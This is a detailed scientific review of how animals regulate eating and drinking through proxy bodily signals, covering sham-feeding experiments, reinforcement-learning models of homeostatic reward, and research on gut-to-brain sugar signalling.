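# Proxy signals of bodily state: sham feeding, early satiety and sensor tampering in homeostatic reward

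## True bodily state, its proxies, and reward as the reduction of need

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood concentration and stored energy within narrow bounds. Part of this requires no behaviour. For example, a dehydrated mammal's kidneys save water by concentrating the urine. But the kidneys only slow the loss, and the animal eventually has to eat and drink. It must start at roughly the right time and then solve the harder problem of stopping at roughly the right amount.

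Survival depends on the body's true state, meaning physical quantities such as the amount of stored fat or the concentration of the blood. The brain cannot measure most of these quantities directly, so it relies on proxy signals, which it can measure and which usually change with the true state. These include the taste of food, the stretch of the stomach wall, and the level of leptin, a hormone that is more abundant in the blood of fatter animals.

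Blood concentration is the bodily state that the brain comes closest to sensing directly. Grove and Knight (2024), in *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite*, describe neurons near the brain's third ventricle that lie outside the blood-brain barrier and become active when concentrated blood draws water out of them and shrinks them. People feel thirsty when their blood concentration rises by as little as 1–3%. This signal is good but still a proxy, because it reflects the shrinking of certain cells in one place and responds late while an animal is drinking.

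### A drink takes minutes, its absorption up to an hour

According to Grove and Knight, water takes 30 to 60 minutes to pass fully into a person's blood, while thirsty dogs in early experiments drank enough to replace their whole deficit in as little as two minutes. *Volume kinetic evaluation of fluid turnover after oral intake of tap water* gives a finer estimate, based on how much ten volunteers' blood was diluted over time after they drank tap water. In the fitted curve, absorption begins after about 8 minutes, and then about 5% of the water still in the gut enters the blood each minute. This gives a half-life of about 14 minutes, so roughly two-thirds of the water has been absorbed half an hour after drinking, and a little over nine-tenths after an hour.

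An animal that stopped drinking only when its blood had recovered would drink too much, because blood takes time to recover after water is swallowed. In *Thirst following water deprivation in humans*, Rolls, Wood and colleagues (1980) kept five men from drinking for 24 hours, then gave them tap water for an hour and took blood every few minutes. The men's plasma osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the fluid part of the blood) rose from 282 to 290 mosmol/kg during the day without water. They drank 65% of the hour's total in the first 2.5 minutes, but their osmolality did not stay reliably below the raised level until 12.5 minutes into the drinking. By 15 minutes it was near normal.

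If the men had kept drinking at their opening pace until the 12.5-minute mark, they would have drunk five times 65% of what they actually drank in the hour, or 3.25 times that amount. This is an upper bound, since hardly anyone can gulp water for twelve minutes. But even if they had halved their pace after the first 2.5 minutes, they would have drunk about twice the actual amount, and much of it would still have been in the gut, where it would go on to dilute blood that had already recovered. Such overshoot is dangerous if it goes far enough. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* (Ryan, 2018) lists a severe fall in blood sodium and swelling of the brain among the potentially lethal results of overhydration.

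So something has to slow the drinking before the blood changes much. The men attributed the slowing to a full stomach, which is a proxy for bodily state.

The delay argument is strongest for this early slowing and weaker for the moment when drinking stops. Wood, Maddison and colleagues (1980), in *Drinking in rhesus monkeys*, found that monkeys slowed after 2 to 4 minutes with no change in their blood, but that their plasma was significantly diluted by the time they stopped, at 10 minutes. In *Post-Exercise Voluntary Drinking Cessation Is Associated with the Normalization of Plasma Osmolality*, people rehydrating after exercise took 46.7 minutes on average to stop. By then their plasma osmolality was back at or below its earlier level, although their bodies were still short of water overall. Ryan counts dogs, camels and sheep among the animals that replace a deficit at once, and rats, horses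 and humans among those that may take hours, which gives changes in the blood time to contribute to stopping.

For food, the delay can hardly be shorter, since most food has to break down before anything can cross the gut wall. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory studies hunger and thirst, told Scientific American that "the logic is very similar in both systems", with a fast signal from the mouth or throat estimating the amount and a slower one from the gut confirming it a couple of minutes later. Satiation, which ends a meal, has to rely on early signals like these, while satiety, the absence of hunger between meals, can draw on later ones. Signals from the mouth are not enough by themselves to end a meal, at least in rats. According to *Learning of food preferences*, a hungry rat goes on eating for hours in sham feeding, where swallowed food drains out through a tube in the stomach before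 the body can absorb it.

### From Hull's drives to learned behaviour

A theory of eating and drinking must explain why an animal seeks food or water as well as why it stops. The American psychologist Clark Hull proposed an explanation of this seeking that dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. In his drive-reduction theory, a need is a departure of the internal state from its optimum. This need creates a drive that motivates the animal, and an outcome is rewarding because it reduces the drive. A food pellet is therefore worth more to a hungry rat than to a sated one.

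Several findings conflict with the theory that reward is the reduction of need. Animals eat and drink before they have any detectable deficit. Money rewards people but reduces no bodily need. Rats that quickly learn to run down an alley to drink milk show no interest in running for milk that goes straight into the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, count this last result among the main difficulties for theories of this family. They also point out that classical accounts of bodily regulation took for granted that an animal knows which action will repair which deficit.

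Reinforcement learning is a theory of how an agent, which may be an animal or a computer program, could learn from experience which actions bring reward. The agent is in some situation (a state), picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. Over time it learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each state. The estimate includes later rewards, but the agent multiplies each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. When things turn out better or worse than estimated, the agent shifts the estimate by a fraction of the difference, which is called the reward prediction error, and it comes to favour the actions with higher estimates. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons carry this error signal. The theory does not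 specify what the reward is, so the designer of an artificial agent has to choose it, and anyone modelling a rat has to guess what the rat's reward is.

Keramati and Gutkin combined the two theories in 2011 by using drive reduction as the reward from which a reinforcement learning agent learns its behaviour. This answers the first two objections to Hull fairly easily. The agent can learn to eat before a deficit arises, and money gains value by predicting things that do reduce a drive. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) propose the same reward as a basis for autonomous robots, which would also have to estimate their internal states from sensors.

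### Drive and homeostatic reward

The fullest version of the model is that of Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. It begins with a list of regulated variables, say energy and water. Each has a setpoint, the value that the regulating system treats as ideal. Writing $h_i^*$ for the setpoint of variable $i$ and $h_i$ for its present value, the drive is

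$$D(H) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n \right)^{1/m}$$

that is, the $m$-th root of the summed deviations, each raised to the power $n$. Drive is zero at the setpoint and grows with distance from it, on either side. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K$, the homeostatic reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose the setpoints for energy and water are both 10, in arbitrary units, and an animal has its energy at 7 and its water at 6. With $m = n = 2$, its drive is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A meal worth 3 units of energy would reduce the drive to 4, a reward of 1. A drink worth 4 units of water would reduce it to 3, a reward of 2, so the drink is the better choice. Once the animal has drunk, the same meal reduces the drive from 3 to 0, a reward of 3. The meal is therefore less rewarding while the animal is thirsty, which matches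 the well-known experimental finding that thirst suppresses animals' responses for food. Eating more after reaching the setpoint would raise the drive and so earn a negative reward.

The choice $m = n = 2$ gives ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 text prints "m = n = 1" here, which must be a slip, because those values give the sum of the absolute deviations (7 in the example). Their 2011 paper and the 2025 restatement both use $m = n = 2$.

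The exponents also determine how reward depends on hunger. With a single variable and $m = n$, a unit of food gives the same reward however hungry the animal is. Hungrier animals get more reward from it only if $n > m$. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, for example, drive is the square of the deficit, so reducing the deficit from 4 to 3 gives a reward of 7, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives only 3. The 2014 paper requires $n > m > 1$. The other two papers have $m > n$, which in the same formula would make a pellet less rewarding to a starving animal than to a slightly hungry one.

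Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent maximising its discounted homeostatic reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoint. The reason is easy to see when time runs in steps. Each step pays $D_t - D_{t+1}$, so without discounting everything in the middle of the sum cancels, and the total is just the first drive minus the last. An agent could wander to the edge of starvation and back at no cost. With γ below 1 the cancellation leaves a remainder:

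$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The agent cannot change $D_0$, so it can collect more reward only by keeping later drives small, especially the near ones. It also cannot gain by starving itself to make the next meal more rewarding. Moving from a drive of 0 to a drive of 2 gives a reward of −2 now, and moving back gives +2 one step later, which is worth only 1.8 now at γ = 0.9.

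### Three places where the calculation can go wrong

The proof assumes that the quantities in the formula are the true ones, but the estimated effect of an outcome, the sensed state and the computed reward may each differ from the true value.

The real effect $K$ of food or water arrives late, for the timing reasons above. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain computes reward from an effect it estimates from taste and other sensed properties, and they note that reward-seeking keeps the body stable only as long as this estimate is unbiased. Saccharin biases the estimate because it tastes as if it contained energy but contains none, and animals still seek it. In the worked example, a sip of saccharin that tasted like 3 units of energy would give a reward of 1 but leave the drive at 5, so the next sip would give the same reward. The cancellation that protected the agent from pointless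 loops no longer occurs, so only learning could stop the sipping.

The sensed state, meaning the internal state as the sensors report it, can be wrong even when the estimates about food and drink are right. In the 1950s Bengt Andersson infused small amounts of strong salt solution into the hypothalamus of goats, close to the sensors of blood concentration, and one goat drank nine litres of water in an hour. Suppose an animal's energy is at 7 and its water is at the setpoint of 10, but the water sensor reads 6. Drinking 4 units then earns a computed reward of 2, while the true drive rises from 3 to 5. If the sensor's error is constant, the cancellation still holds, and the agent regulates well around the wrong value. An agent that could change the reading at will, which is sensor tampering, would not need to drink.

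Errors can also enter after both of these inputs, in the reward itself. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ for very palatable food, which does not depend on need:

$$r(H, K) = D(H) - D(H + K) + T$$

For an animal at its setpoint, one surplus unit of food has a homeostatic reward of −1. A bonus of 1.5 raises the total to +0.5, so the animal eats. As long as $n$ is greater than $m$, each further unit has a more negative homeostatic reward than the last, and the simulated animals settle at a level above the setpoint. Wireheading, which is obtaining reward by acting on one's own reward channel, also corrupts the computed reward, but it involves no food, so there is no growing surplus to stop it.

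## Sham feeding: eating when the food never reaches the intestine

Sham feeding separates the estimated effect of food from its real effect, since the animal tastes food that it never absorbs. Hungry monkeys that sham feed eat far more than a normal meal. Hungry rats do too after some practice, and part of their overeating depends on learning. The popular claim that sham-fed animals never stop eating is exaggerated.

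### How the food gets out

The oldest method is to make an opening in the oesophagus. Swallowed food falls out there and never reaches the stomach, so experimenters have to feed the animal through a separate opening into the stomach.

Experimenters who work with rats usually use an open stomach tube instead. For *An Investigation of the Parameters of CCK-Induced Satiety*, Forsyth (1984) set a steel tube, about a centimetre long and slightly less wide, into the wall of each rat's stomach and led it out through the skin, where a screw kept it closed. On test days, after the rat had gone 17 hours without food, he took out the screw, rinsed the stomach with warm water and attached a drain that hung through a slot in the cage floor. The rat then drank sugar solution for an hour while the solution ran straight out of its stomach. Afterwards he put the screw back and gave the rat ordinary food.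 Rats can eat normally with the screw in place, so each animal can serve as its own control.

An open stomach tube keeps food out of the gut less completely than an opening in the oesophagus, because the food still touches the stomach lining and some may pass into the intestine. In *Effect of Diet on Preference and Intake of Sucrose*, the experimenters checked every tube for proper drainage, because sugar that reaches the intestine can change how much a rat later wants the taste.

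People can sham feed without surgery by chewing food and spitting it out. This also removes swallowing, and the person knows that no food is reaching the stomach.

| Preparation | Signals that remain | Signals that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Opening in the oesophagus | Smell, taste, chewing, swallowing | Everything from the stomach onwards |
| Open stomach tube | The same, plus brief contact with the stomach wall | Stomach stretch, intestinal signals, absorption |
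| Open tube in the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine) | The same, plus a partly filled stomach | Most intestinal signals and absorption |
| Chewing and spitting | Smell, taste, chewing | Swallowing and everything after it |

### From Pavlov's dogs to rats

Ivan Pavlov sham fed dogs with an opening in the oesophagus during the digestion research that won him a Nobel Prize in 1904. He was mainly interested in how appetite makes the stomach secrete its juices, but he also noticed that the dogs ate very long meals. *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas* (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973) reports that Janowitz and Grossman confirmed this in 1949. It also reports that a normal rat stops eating within ten minutes, grooms for a while and then usually sleeps. This sequence became a standard sign that an animal had stopped because it had eaten enough, not because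 it felt ill or was disturbed.

Long meals in dogs show that some signal from below the throat normally helps to end a meal. In 1973 Davis and Campbell showed how closely rats follow such a signal. They let rats drink milk and then removed half of it from their stomachs. The rats started drinking again within about three minutes and took almost exactly as much as they had lost, so they were not relying only on how much they had tasted. The amount they drank afterwards also varied with the amount removed.

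The next year, Young and colleagues published *Absence of satiety during sham feeding in the rat*, which used an open stomach tube. They also drained the stomachs of rats that had just finished a normal meal after an overnight fast, and all the rats began eating again within 10 to 30 minutes.

Davis and Campbell's 1973 experiment also gave evidence of two signals that stop a meal, according to Davis's long-time collaborator G. P. Smith, but this finding got less attention. One signal seemed to come from tension in the stomach wall and set an upper limit on the meal. The other seemed to be a learned response to taste, because the rats' intake climbed as they gained experience of sham feeding. Smith's account appears in *Remembering John (Jack) D. Davis and His Science*, a memorial page from SSIB, a society of researchers who study eating and drinking.

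### Four monkeys with two tubes each

An open stomach tube cuts off signals from both the stomach and the intestine. To separate these signals, Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls (1981), in *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys*, fitted four male monkeys with one tube in the stomach and another in the duodenum, two centimetres past the stomach's outlet. The tubes let the researchers drain food from either place or put it directly into the intestine.

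The monkeys had no food from five in the afternoon until a test the next morning. During the test, they sat for 40 minutes in front of a spout that supplied chocolate-flavoured liquid food containing 1 kcal per millilitre. An observer behind one-way glass recorded their intake and behaviour every minute.

With both tubes closed, the monkeys sucked eagerly for about five minutes and then slowed. By ten minutes they had drunk 85% of their total intake for the test. They groomed their arms, looked around the cubicle and appeared to go to sleep.

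With the stomach tube open, the monkeys began drinking at a rate that did not differ significantly from normal, but they kept that pace until near the end of the test. They drank 887 ml on average, 2.9 times their normal intake and roughly a quarter of their body weight. They rarely paused for more than a minute and never went through the usual sequence of grooming and sleep. Gibbs and colleagues describe them as seeming "locked" to the spout.

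If the open tube had made the monkeys hungrier or the food more attractive, they would probably have started faster, but the starting rates were equal. The open tube seems instead to have removed something that would have slowed them later. Drainage was also good, since Gibbs and colleagues counted only tests in which more fluid came out of the tube than the monkey had drunk (stomach juices can add to the volume). They validated this rule by drying and weighing samples.

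The researchers first had to show that food reaches the intestine early enough to trigger a signal to stop eating. They mixed barium, which shows up on X-rays, into the food of two monkeys and X-rayed each monkey when it stopped eating. Food had already spread through three successive portions of the duodenum, but it also filled much of the stomach, so the signal could have come from either organ.

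They then closed the stomach tube and let food drain from the duodenum. The monkeys drank 596 ml, about twice the normal amount, and again did not groom and sleep. This drain worked less well, returning only 66% of what they drank, and the remaining 200 ml or so was still in their stomachs at the end. The monkeys kept eating despite this food in their stomachs, which suggests that they were missing a signal from the intestine. Gibbs and colleagues were more cautious because food in the duodenum normally slows stomach emptying, so draining it may have let the stomach empty faster and weakened a signal from the stomach itself.

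The last experiment dealt with this problem. The monkeys sham fed with the stomach tube open, so that their stomachs could not stretch, while the experimenters slowly pushed liquid food into the duodenum. The results depended on the dose:

- Salt water had little or no effect.
- 20 ml of food did not reduce sham feeding significantly.
- About 40 ml stopped every monkey for a time, after which it began to sham feed again.
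- 60 ml suppressed sham feeding until the end of the test.

The monkeys that stopped also groomed, looked around and seemed to fall asleep, as they did after a real meal. Then they suddenly woke up and went back to the spout. An amount equal to about 15% of a normal meal had produced the whole sequence without stretching the stomach.

The monkeys kept eating vigorously for four to eight minutes after the infusion ended. Gibbs and colleagues argued from this delay that the infusion did not hurt. This is fairly convincing, since a monkey in pain would be unlikely to keep eating. They also argued from the delay that the signal was a hormone and not a nerve impulse. That inference is weaker, because the food may have needed several minutes to reach sensors further down the gut. But a hormone is plausible, since injections of cholecystokinin, which the intestine releases during meals, stop sham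 feeding in rats.

Gibbs and colleagues had not measured how much food leaves a monkey's stomach during a normal meal, so they could not say whether 40 ml in eight minutes was realistic.

The experimenters left open the possibility that the stomach plays a part. The monkeys drank nearly 300 ml less with the duodenal tube open than with the stomach tube open, and signals from a partly filled stomach may account for the difference. When the experimenters emptied the stomachs of three monkeys straight after a normal meal, the monkeys soon started eating again. The longer the experimenters waited before emptying the stomach, the longer the monkeys took to resume, perhaps because other signals had taken over by then.

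In rats, the stomach can contribute more to ending a meal than these results suggest. In 1978, two groups stopped food from leaving rats' stomachs, one by tightening a noose around the outlet, and the rats still ate meals of about normal size. Monkeys and rats may differ, or the stomach and intestine may be able to substitute for each other. Food in the intestine may also normally work by keeping the stomach full, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the monkeys given infusions stopped eating while their stomachs drained freely.

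Gibbs and colleagues could not tell whether the intestinal signal arises before or after absorption. *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines* (Koopmans, 1978) suggests that absorption matters little to meal size in rats in the short run. Rats that lost a substantial part of their food from the intestines did not eat more for five days, whereas rats given diluted food make up the difference within a day. Presumably the lost food had already triggered the signals that stop eating as it passed through the gut, so the rats ate normal amounts despite absorbing much less.

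### A stopping signal that rats unlearn

Blonde, Price and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* that rats eat roughly a normal amount the first time they sham feed with an open stomach tube, and that their intake grows only with further tests. Davis and Campbell had seen the same increase in 1973.

In 1990, Davis and Smith gave rats 0.8 M sucrose (about 27 grams of sugar per 100 ml) in consecutive sham-feeding tests, and the rats' intake rose from one test to the next. Intake did not rise if the rats had two real meals between tests.

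Davis and Smith explained this by classical conditioning. When a rat drinks syrup normally, the effects in the gut follow the taste by some minutes. After enough meals, the taste alone begins to restrain drinking because it predicts those effects. In sham feeding the effects never follow, so the rat loses the learned restraint over several tests. Real meals maintain the restraint by pairing the taste with the effects again.

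Growing familiarity with the tube and the test cage can't easily explain the rise, because it should have built up across the sham tests whether or not the rats had real meals in between, yet two real meals prevented the rise. Gowans (1992) also notes that rats learn to connect a taste with its nutritional after-effects through real feeding and not through sham feeding, as the explanation based on learning requires.

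Davis, Smith and other colleagues later found that the rise in intake depends on the sugar's concentration. This makes sense if rats learn the restraint from the sugar's effects in the gut. Concentrated sugar has larger effects there, so its taste should acquire a stronger restraint, leaving the rat with more restraint to lose when it sham feeds. Normal intake also fits this explanation. Rats that sham feed drink more of a solution the sweeter it is, whereas rats that drink normally take the most at a medium concentration, because effects in the gut limit their intake of stronger solutions.

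Experience with artificial sweeteners seems to weaken the restraint in a similar way. In *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, rats that had previously consumed saccharin worked harder for sugar pellets than rats that had not, and their response rate fell less with each pellet they ate. Saccharin solution does reach the stomach and stretch it, so it lacked only the energy that sweet taste normally predicts.

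Rats can also learn to stop eating sooner. Blonde and colleagues gave rats a gastric bypass, an operation that makes food pass quickly into the intestine. At their first meal of rich food after recovery, they ate about as much as rats without the bypass, but by the second meal they were eating less. Blonde and colleagues suspect that the rats were avoiding the unpleasant effects of eating too much at once. This may be a different kind of learning from that in Davis and Smith's rats, but in both cases meal size changed with the consequences of earlier meals.

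The monkey results are harder to explain by learned restraint. Gibbs and colleagues alternated sham tests with normal tests of the same food, which should have kept any learned restraint in place, but the monkeys still drank nearly three times their normal amount during sham tests. One monkey had only a single test with the stomach tube open and behaved like the rest. The monkeys' food contained about as much energy per millilitre as Davis and Smith's syrup, so energy content can't explain why the monkeys and rats differed. Perhaps monkeys depend less on learned restraint than rats do, or restraint develops more readily to a plain sugar taste than to a mixed food.

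In rats, this learning affects how to interpret the published intake figures. *Effect of Diet on Preference and Intake of Sucrose* gave its rats three one-hour training sessions and then kept testing them until their intake was stable. This is a sensible way to get clean measurements, but the rats may have already lost much of their learned restraint by then. Their intake may therefore reflect the loss of that restraint as well as the absence of gut signals.

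### Hull's dog

A well-known experiment, published by Hull and three colleagues in 1951, provides contrary evidence. A single dog, sham fed repeatedly, ate vigorously at first and then gradually gave up. Hull's drive-reduction theory would predict this, since food that never reaches the body reduces no need.

Gibbs and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that the result generalises. Nobody had repeated it in any species. James sham fed a dog over two years, and its intake stayed far above normal throughout. Gibbs and a colleague had also tested monkeys frequently for up to a year without seeing any decline, although they had not published these results.

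James's evidence also comes from a single dog, so these two cases alone would settle little. Thirlby and Feldman, in *Effect of chronic sham feeding on maximal gastric acid secretion*, add some indirect support. They repeatedly sham-fed six dogs to stimulate the nerves to the stomach, which would have been a poor method if dogs usually lost interest. But they were studying stomach acid, not appetite. The better argument against Hull's result is that Davis and Smith's rats changed in the opposite direction with practice. Hull's dog may have given up because of something peculiar to that dog or its surgery, but it is impossible to tell from one animal.

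### When sham-fed animals slow down

Rats new to sham feeding stop after a roughly normal amount, and even the monkeys with open stomach tubes tapered off towards the end of their 40 minutes. Forsyth writes that a food-deprived rat with an open stomach tube "feeds continuously and never sates", and many other writers say much the same. This reasonably describes a hungry, practised rat during a test of about an hour, but it is wrong as a general statement.

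Repeated tasting alone slows eating somewhat. In *Does Oral Experience Terminate Ingestion*, Swithers and Hall (1994) found that rat pups respond less and less to a sweet solution repeatedly delivered into the mouth. The decline is specific to the flavour and can last several hours. In *Habituation of Oral Responding in Adult Rats*, Swithers and Martinson (1998) found a similar decline in adults given a small squirt of flavoured food once a minute. When the flavour stayed the same, the rats made fewer mouth movements by the end of the test. Similarly, when people eat a meal, the food they are eating loses its appeal faster than foods they have not yet touched. This effect is too weak to end a meal at the normal size, since the monkeys tripled theirs, but it may explain why they slowed at all.

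An animal's nutritional state also affects how much it sham feeds. VanderWeele and Van Itallie (1983), in *Sham feeding is inhibited by dietary-induced obesity in rats*, kept six rats on cookies, milk and fatty food for 17 weeks. Once these rats had grown heavier than six others on plain chow, they sham fed less. Bedard (1989) injected glucose into rats' abdomens, which reduced their intake by up to about 42% during sham feeding and by more when the stomach tube was closed. A rat with an open stomach tube therefore still has other information about its energy supply, even though it lacks the signals that normally track the meal in progress.

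Imperfect drainage can also make an animal stop sham feeding. The monkey infusions showed that a modest amount of food in the intestine is enough to stop it, so a leak could make mouth signals look more powerful than they are. A balloon that stretches the stomach about as much as a normal meal also suppresses sham feeding.

### Dopamine during sham feeding

These brakes explain why a sham-fed animal slows down, but something must also keep it eating when the food brings no energy. Part of the reason seems to be that tasting food releases dopamine whether or not the food stays in the body. Earlier work had found that both real and sham feeding of sucrose raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. *Sham feeding corn oil increases accumbens dopamine in the rat* (Liang, Hajnal and Norgren, 2006) showed that sham feeding of fat does the same. After a night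 without food or water, rats licked either pure corn oil or distilled water for 20 minutes, on alternate days, while their stomachs drained. Water was a demanding comparison because it involves the same licking and a thirsty rat is likely to want it.

One would expect this if the brain computes reward from the estimated effect of food without waiting for the real one. However, Liang and colleagues collected their samples over 20 minutes, whereas the dopamine bursts that many neuroscientists interpret as reward prediction errors last well under a second. So the measurements can't show whether the rats' dopamine neurons were signalling an error, or whether the signal shrank as the rats learned that nothing followed the taste.

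Dopamine seems to contribute to feeding even when taste is the main thing sustaining it. In *The Effects of Dopamine Antagonists on Sham and Real Feeding* (Duong, 1992), rats given pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, drank less sucrose in both sham and real feeding. Drugs of this kind can also impair movement, so the reduction doesn't prove that the sugar had become less rewarding.

### Sham feeding in people

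Chewing and spitting is a poor way to find out when a person would stop eating, because people know they are not swallowing and may stop out of boredom or embarrassment. It works better for studying how the body prepares for food. Chewing, even just gum, increases saliva and pancreatic secretions and makes the gut release hormones. The digestive system thus responds to signals from the mouth before any food arrives, much as Pavlov found in his dogs.

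*Usability Evaluation of a Virtual Reality Multisensory Sham-Feeding Device* (2025) describes a device for people having surgery for bowel cancer, who may go without food for 48 to 120 hours around the operation. After major abdominal surgery, the gut stops moving properly in roughly 10–27% of patients. The device simulates the sensations of eating in virtual reality and is meant to stimulate stomach acid and gut movement while the patient fasts. The evaluation tested whether patients could use it comfortably. It would take a different trial to show whether the device speeds up recovery or just makes the fast harder to bear.

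## Food delivered past the mouth, and how after-effects retrain taste

The reverse of sham feeding is to put food straight into the stomach, so the animal gets the nutrients without the taste. Rats make little effort to obtain such food, but they quickly come to prefer a flavour that accompanies it.

### Milk by mouth and milk by tube

In 1952 Neal Miller and Marion Kessen compared milk by mouth with milk by stomach tube as rewards. Hungry rats chose between two arms of a T-shaped maze, one leading to milk and the other to salt water. Rats learned to choose the milk side whether they drank the milk or received it by tube, but those that drank it learned faster. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, hungry rats ran eagerly to a place where they could drink milk but walked slowly to one where it was delivered straight to their stomachs. Milk by tube was therefore a weak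 reward, though critics of Hull have sometimes described it as no reward at all.

Ten years later, Epstein and Teitelbaum seemed to show that rats would readily press a bar for food pumped into the stomach. Garvin Holman could not repeat this, and *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how he found out why. Epstein and Teitelbaum had refrigerated their liquid food and run the tube through the nose and throat, so every delivery cooled the rat's throat. Holman's rats also pressed for cold food through such a tube, but they pressed much less when the food was warm or the tube bypassed the throat. The few that kept pressing licked and gnawed the bar, and they did not press a retractable bar that gave them little chance to lick it. Rats pressed again when each infusion came with a sip of weak saccharin solution, although they would not press for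 the saccharin alone. Holman concluded that nutrients in the stomach make mouth sensations more rewarding and probably do not reward bar pressing directly.

Later work by Ivan de Araujo's group challenged this conclusion. Hungry mice kept licking a dry, odourless spout when each lick sent a little fat into their stomachs. They adjusted their licking to the concentration of the fat, which kept their hourly calorie intake fairly constant. The group inferred that animals can regulate calories without any sensation from the mouth. Sclafani objects that licking a dry spout itself produces sensation in the mouth, much as gnawing a bar does. He proposes repeating the experiment with Holman's retractable bar.

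### How a flavour gains value

Holman's other experiment in the same 1968 paper has had more influence. On one day a hungry rat drank a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then received eggnog through its stomach tube. The next day it drank saccharin with a different flavour and then received water. After several pairs of days, Holman offered both flavours at once, with no infusions. The rats took about 65% of their drink from the eggnog-paired flavour during the first 20 minutes, after which the preference faded. Both drinks were equally sweet and had no calories, so the rats must have been choosing based on what had earlier followed each flavour. Researchers call this flavour-nutrient learning.

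Sclafani and Nissenbaum obtained a far stronger preference in *Robust conditioned flavor preference produced by intragastric starch infusions in rats* (1988). Their rats could drink cherry- or grape-flavoured water for 23 hours a day. A pump sent Polycose, a partly digested starch, into a rat's stomach while it drank one flavour, and water while it drank the other. After four days the rats chose the starch-paired flavour 96% of the time, and they still preferred it after four more days in which the pump delivered only water with both flavours. In related experiments the preference lasted as long as 40 days.

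Timing may explain part of the difference from Holman's result, because the starch arrived while Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats were still tasting the flavour. *Abdominal vagotomy does not block carbohydrate-conditioned flavor preferences in rats* (Sclafani and Lucas, 1996) used a delayed procedure and found a preference of only 67% in ordinary rats. But Sclafani and Nissenbaum's rats also had much longer sessions and a simpler food than Holman's.

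The 1988 rats had unlimited chow, so they were not making up a serious deficit. This is a problem for Hull's drive-reduction theory and for a simple version of homeostatic reward, in which extra energy at the setpoint has negative value. But even a well-fed rat is a little hungry before each meal, so some of the infusions may have reduced a small drive.

Pleasant taste can also give value to a flavour. Warwick and Weingarten gave rats two flavoured solutions that were equally palatable but differed in calories, and the rats came to prefer the flavour with more calories. In a second experiment, palatability alone could produce a preference. A flavour mixed with saccharin can therefore become more attractive even though no energy follows it.

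### Mice that cannot taste sugar

*Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues, 2008) studied after-effects without this influence of taste by using mice that lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to detect sweetness. The mice were at first indifferent to sugar water.

Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) describes the training. In daily 30-minute sessions, the mice found sucrose solution on one side of the cage one day and plain water on the other side the next. They gradually began to prefer the sucrose. In a final test with water on both sides, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sucrose had been. When the researchers replaced sucrose with sucralose, an artificial sweetener, these mice developed no preference.

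The dopamine measurements followed the same pattern. Sucrose raised dopamine in the reward regions of both normal and sweet-blind mice, while sucralose raised it only in normal mice. So either sweet taste or the after-effects of sugar can release dopamine on its own.

de Araujo and colleagues attributed the learned preference to calories. Their sucralose control doesn't quite establish this, because sucralose lacks both the calories of sugar and the glucose that the body gets from sucrose. The mice could have been responding to glucose molecules whether or not these supplied energy.

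### From the intestine to the brainstem

Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) tested this possibility in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*. They let mice choose between glucose and acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. At first the mice drank from both bottles, but within 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Mice developed the same preference for MDG, a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy, so the preference in this test depended on the sugar molecule rather than its calories.

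Tan and colleagues traced the signal along the following route:

1. Glucose in the intestine acts on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells of the gut wall.
2. Sensory fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brain, become active. About 4–5% of the vagal sensory neurons that the researchers imaged responded to a ten-second pulse of glucose.
3. These fibres excite neurons in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the organs.

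They then blocked the route at different points. Phlorizin, a drug that blocks SGLT1, removed most of the vagal response to glucose, and cutting the vagus in the neck abolished the brainstem response. They did both tests on anaesthetised mice, so the results show what carries the signal but not what an animal will choose. The behavioural evidence comes from genetically silencing neurons. Mice with silenced vagal sensory neurons never developed the preference for sugar, and neither did mice in which only the sugar-activated brainstem neurons were silenced. The second group still chose either sweet drink over water, so they could taste sweetness and liked it.

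Silencing the brainstem neurons provides better evidence than the vagal manipulation. The latter silenced sensory neurons from many organs, and half the mice did not survive the surgery and injections.

Other experiments make it doubtful that the vagus is the only route. When Sclafani and Lucas cut the abdominal vagus in rats, the rats at first failed to learn a preference for a starch-paired flavour. But the operation can also stop the stomach from emptying properly, and the rats did learn after a switch to liquid food and further training. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which cutting these nerves failed to prevent preferences based on glucose. Some of the signal may travel by another path, perhaps from a glucose sensor in the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver. *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (Zhang,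 Han and colleagues, 2018) links sensing there to the breakdown of sugar for energy. The vagus may matter more for telling sugar from sweetener than for learning about a flavour over several days.

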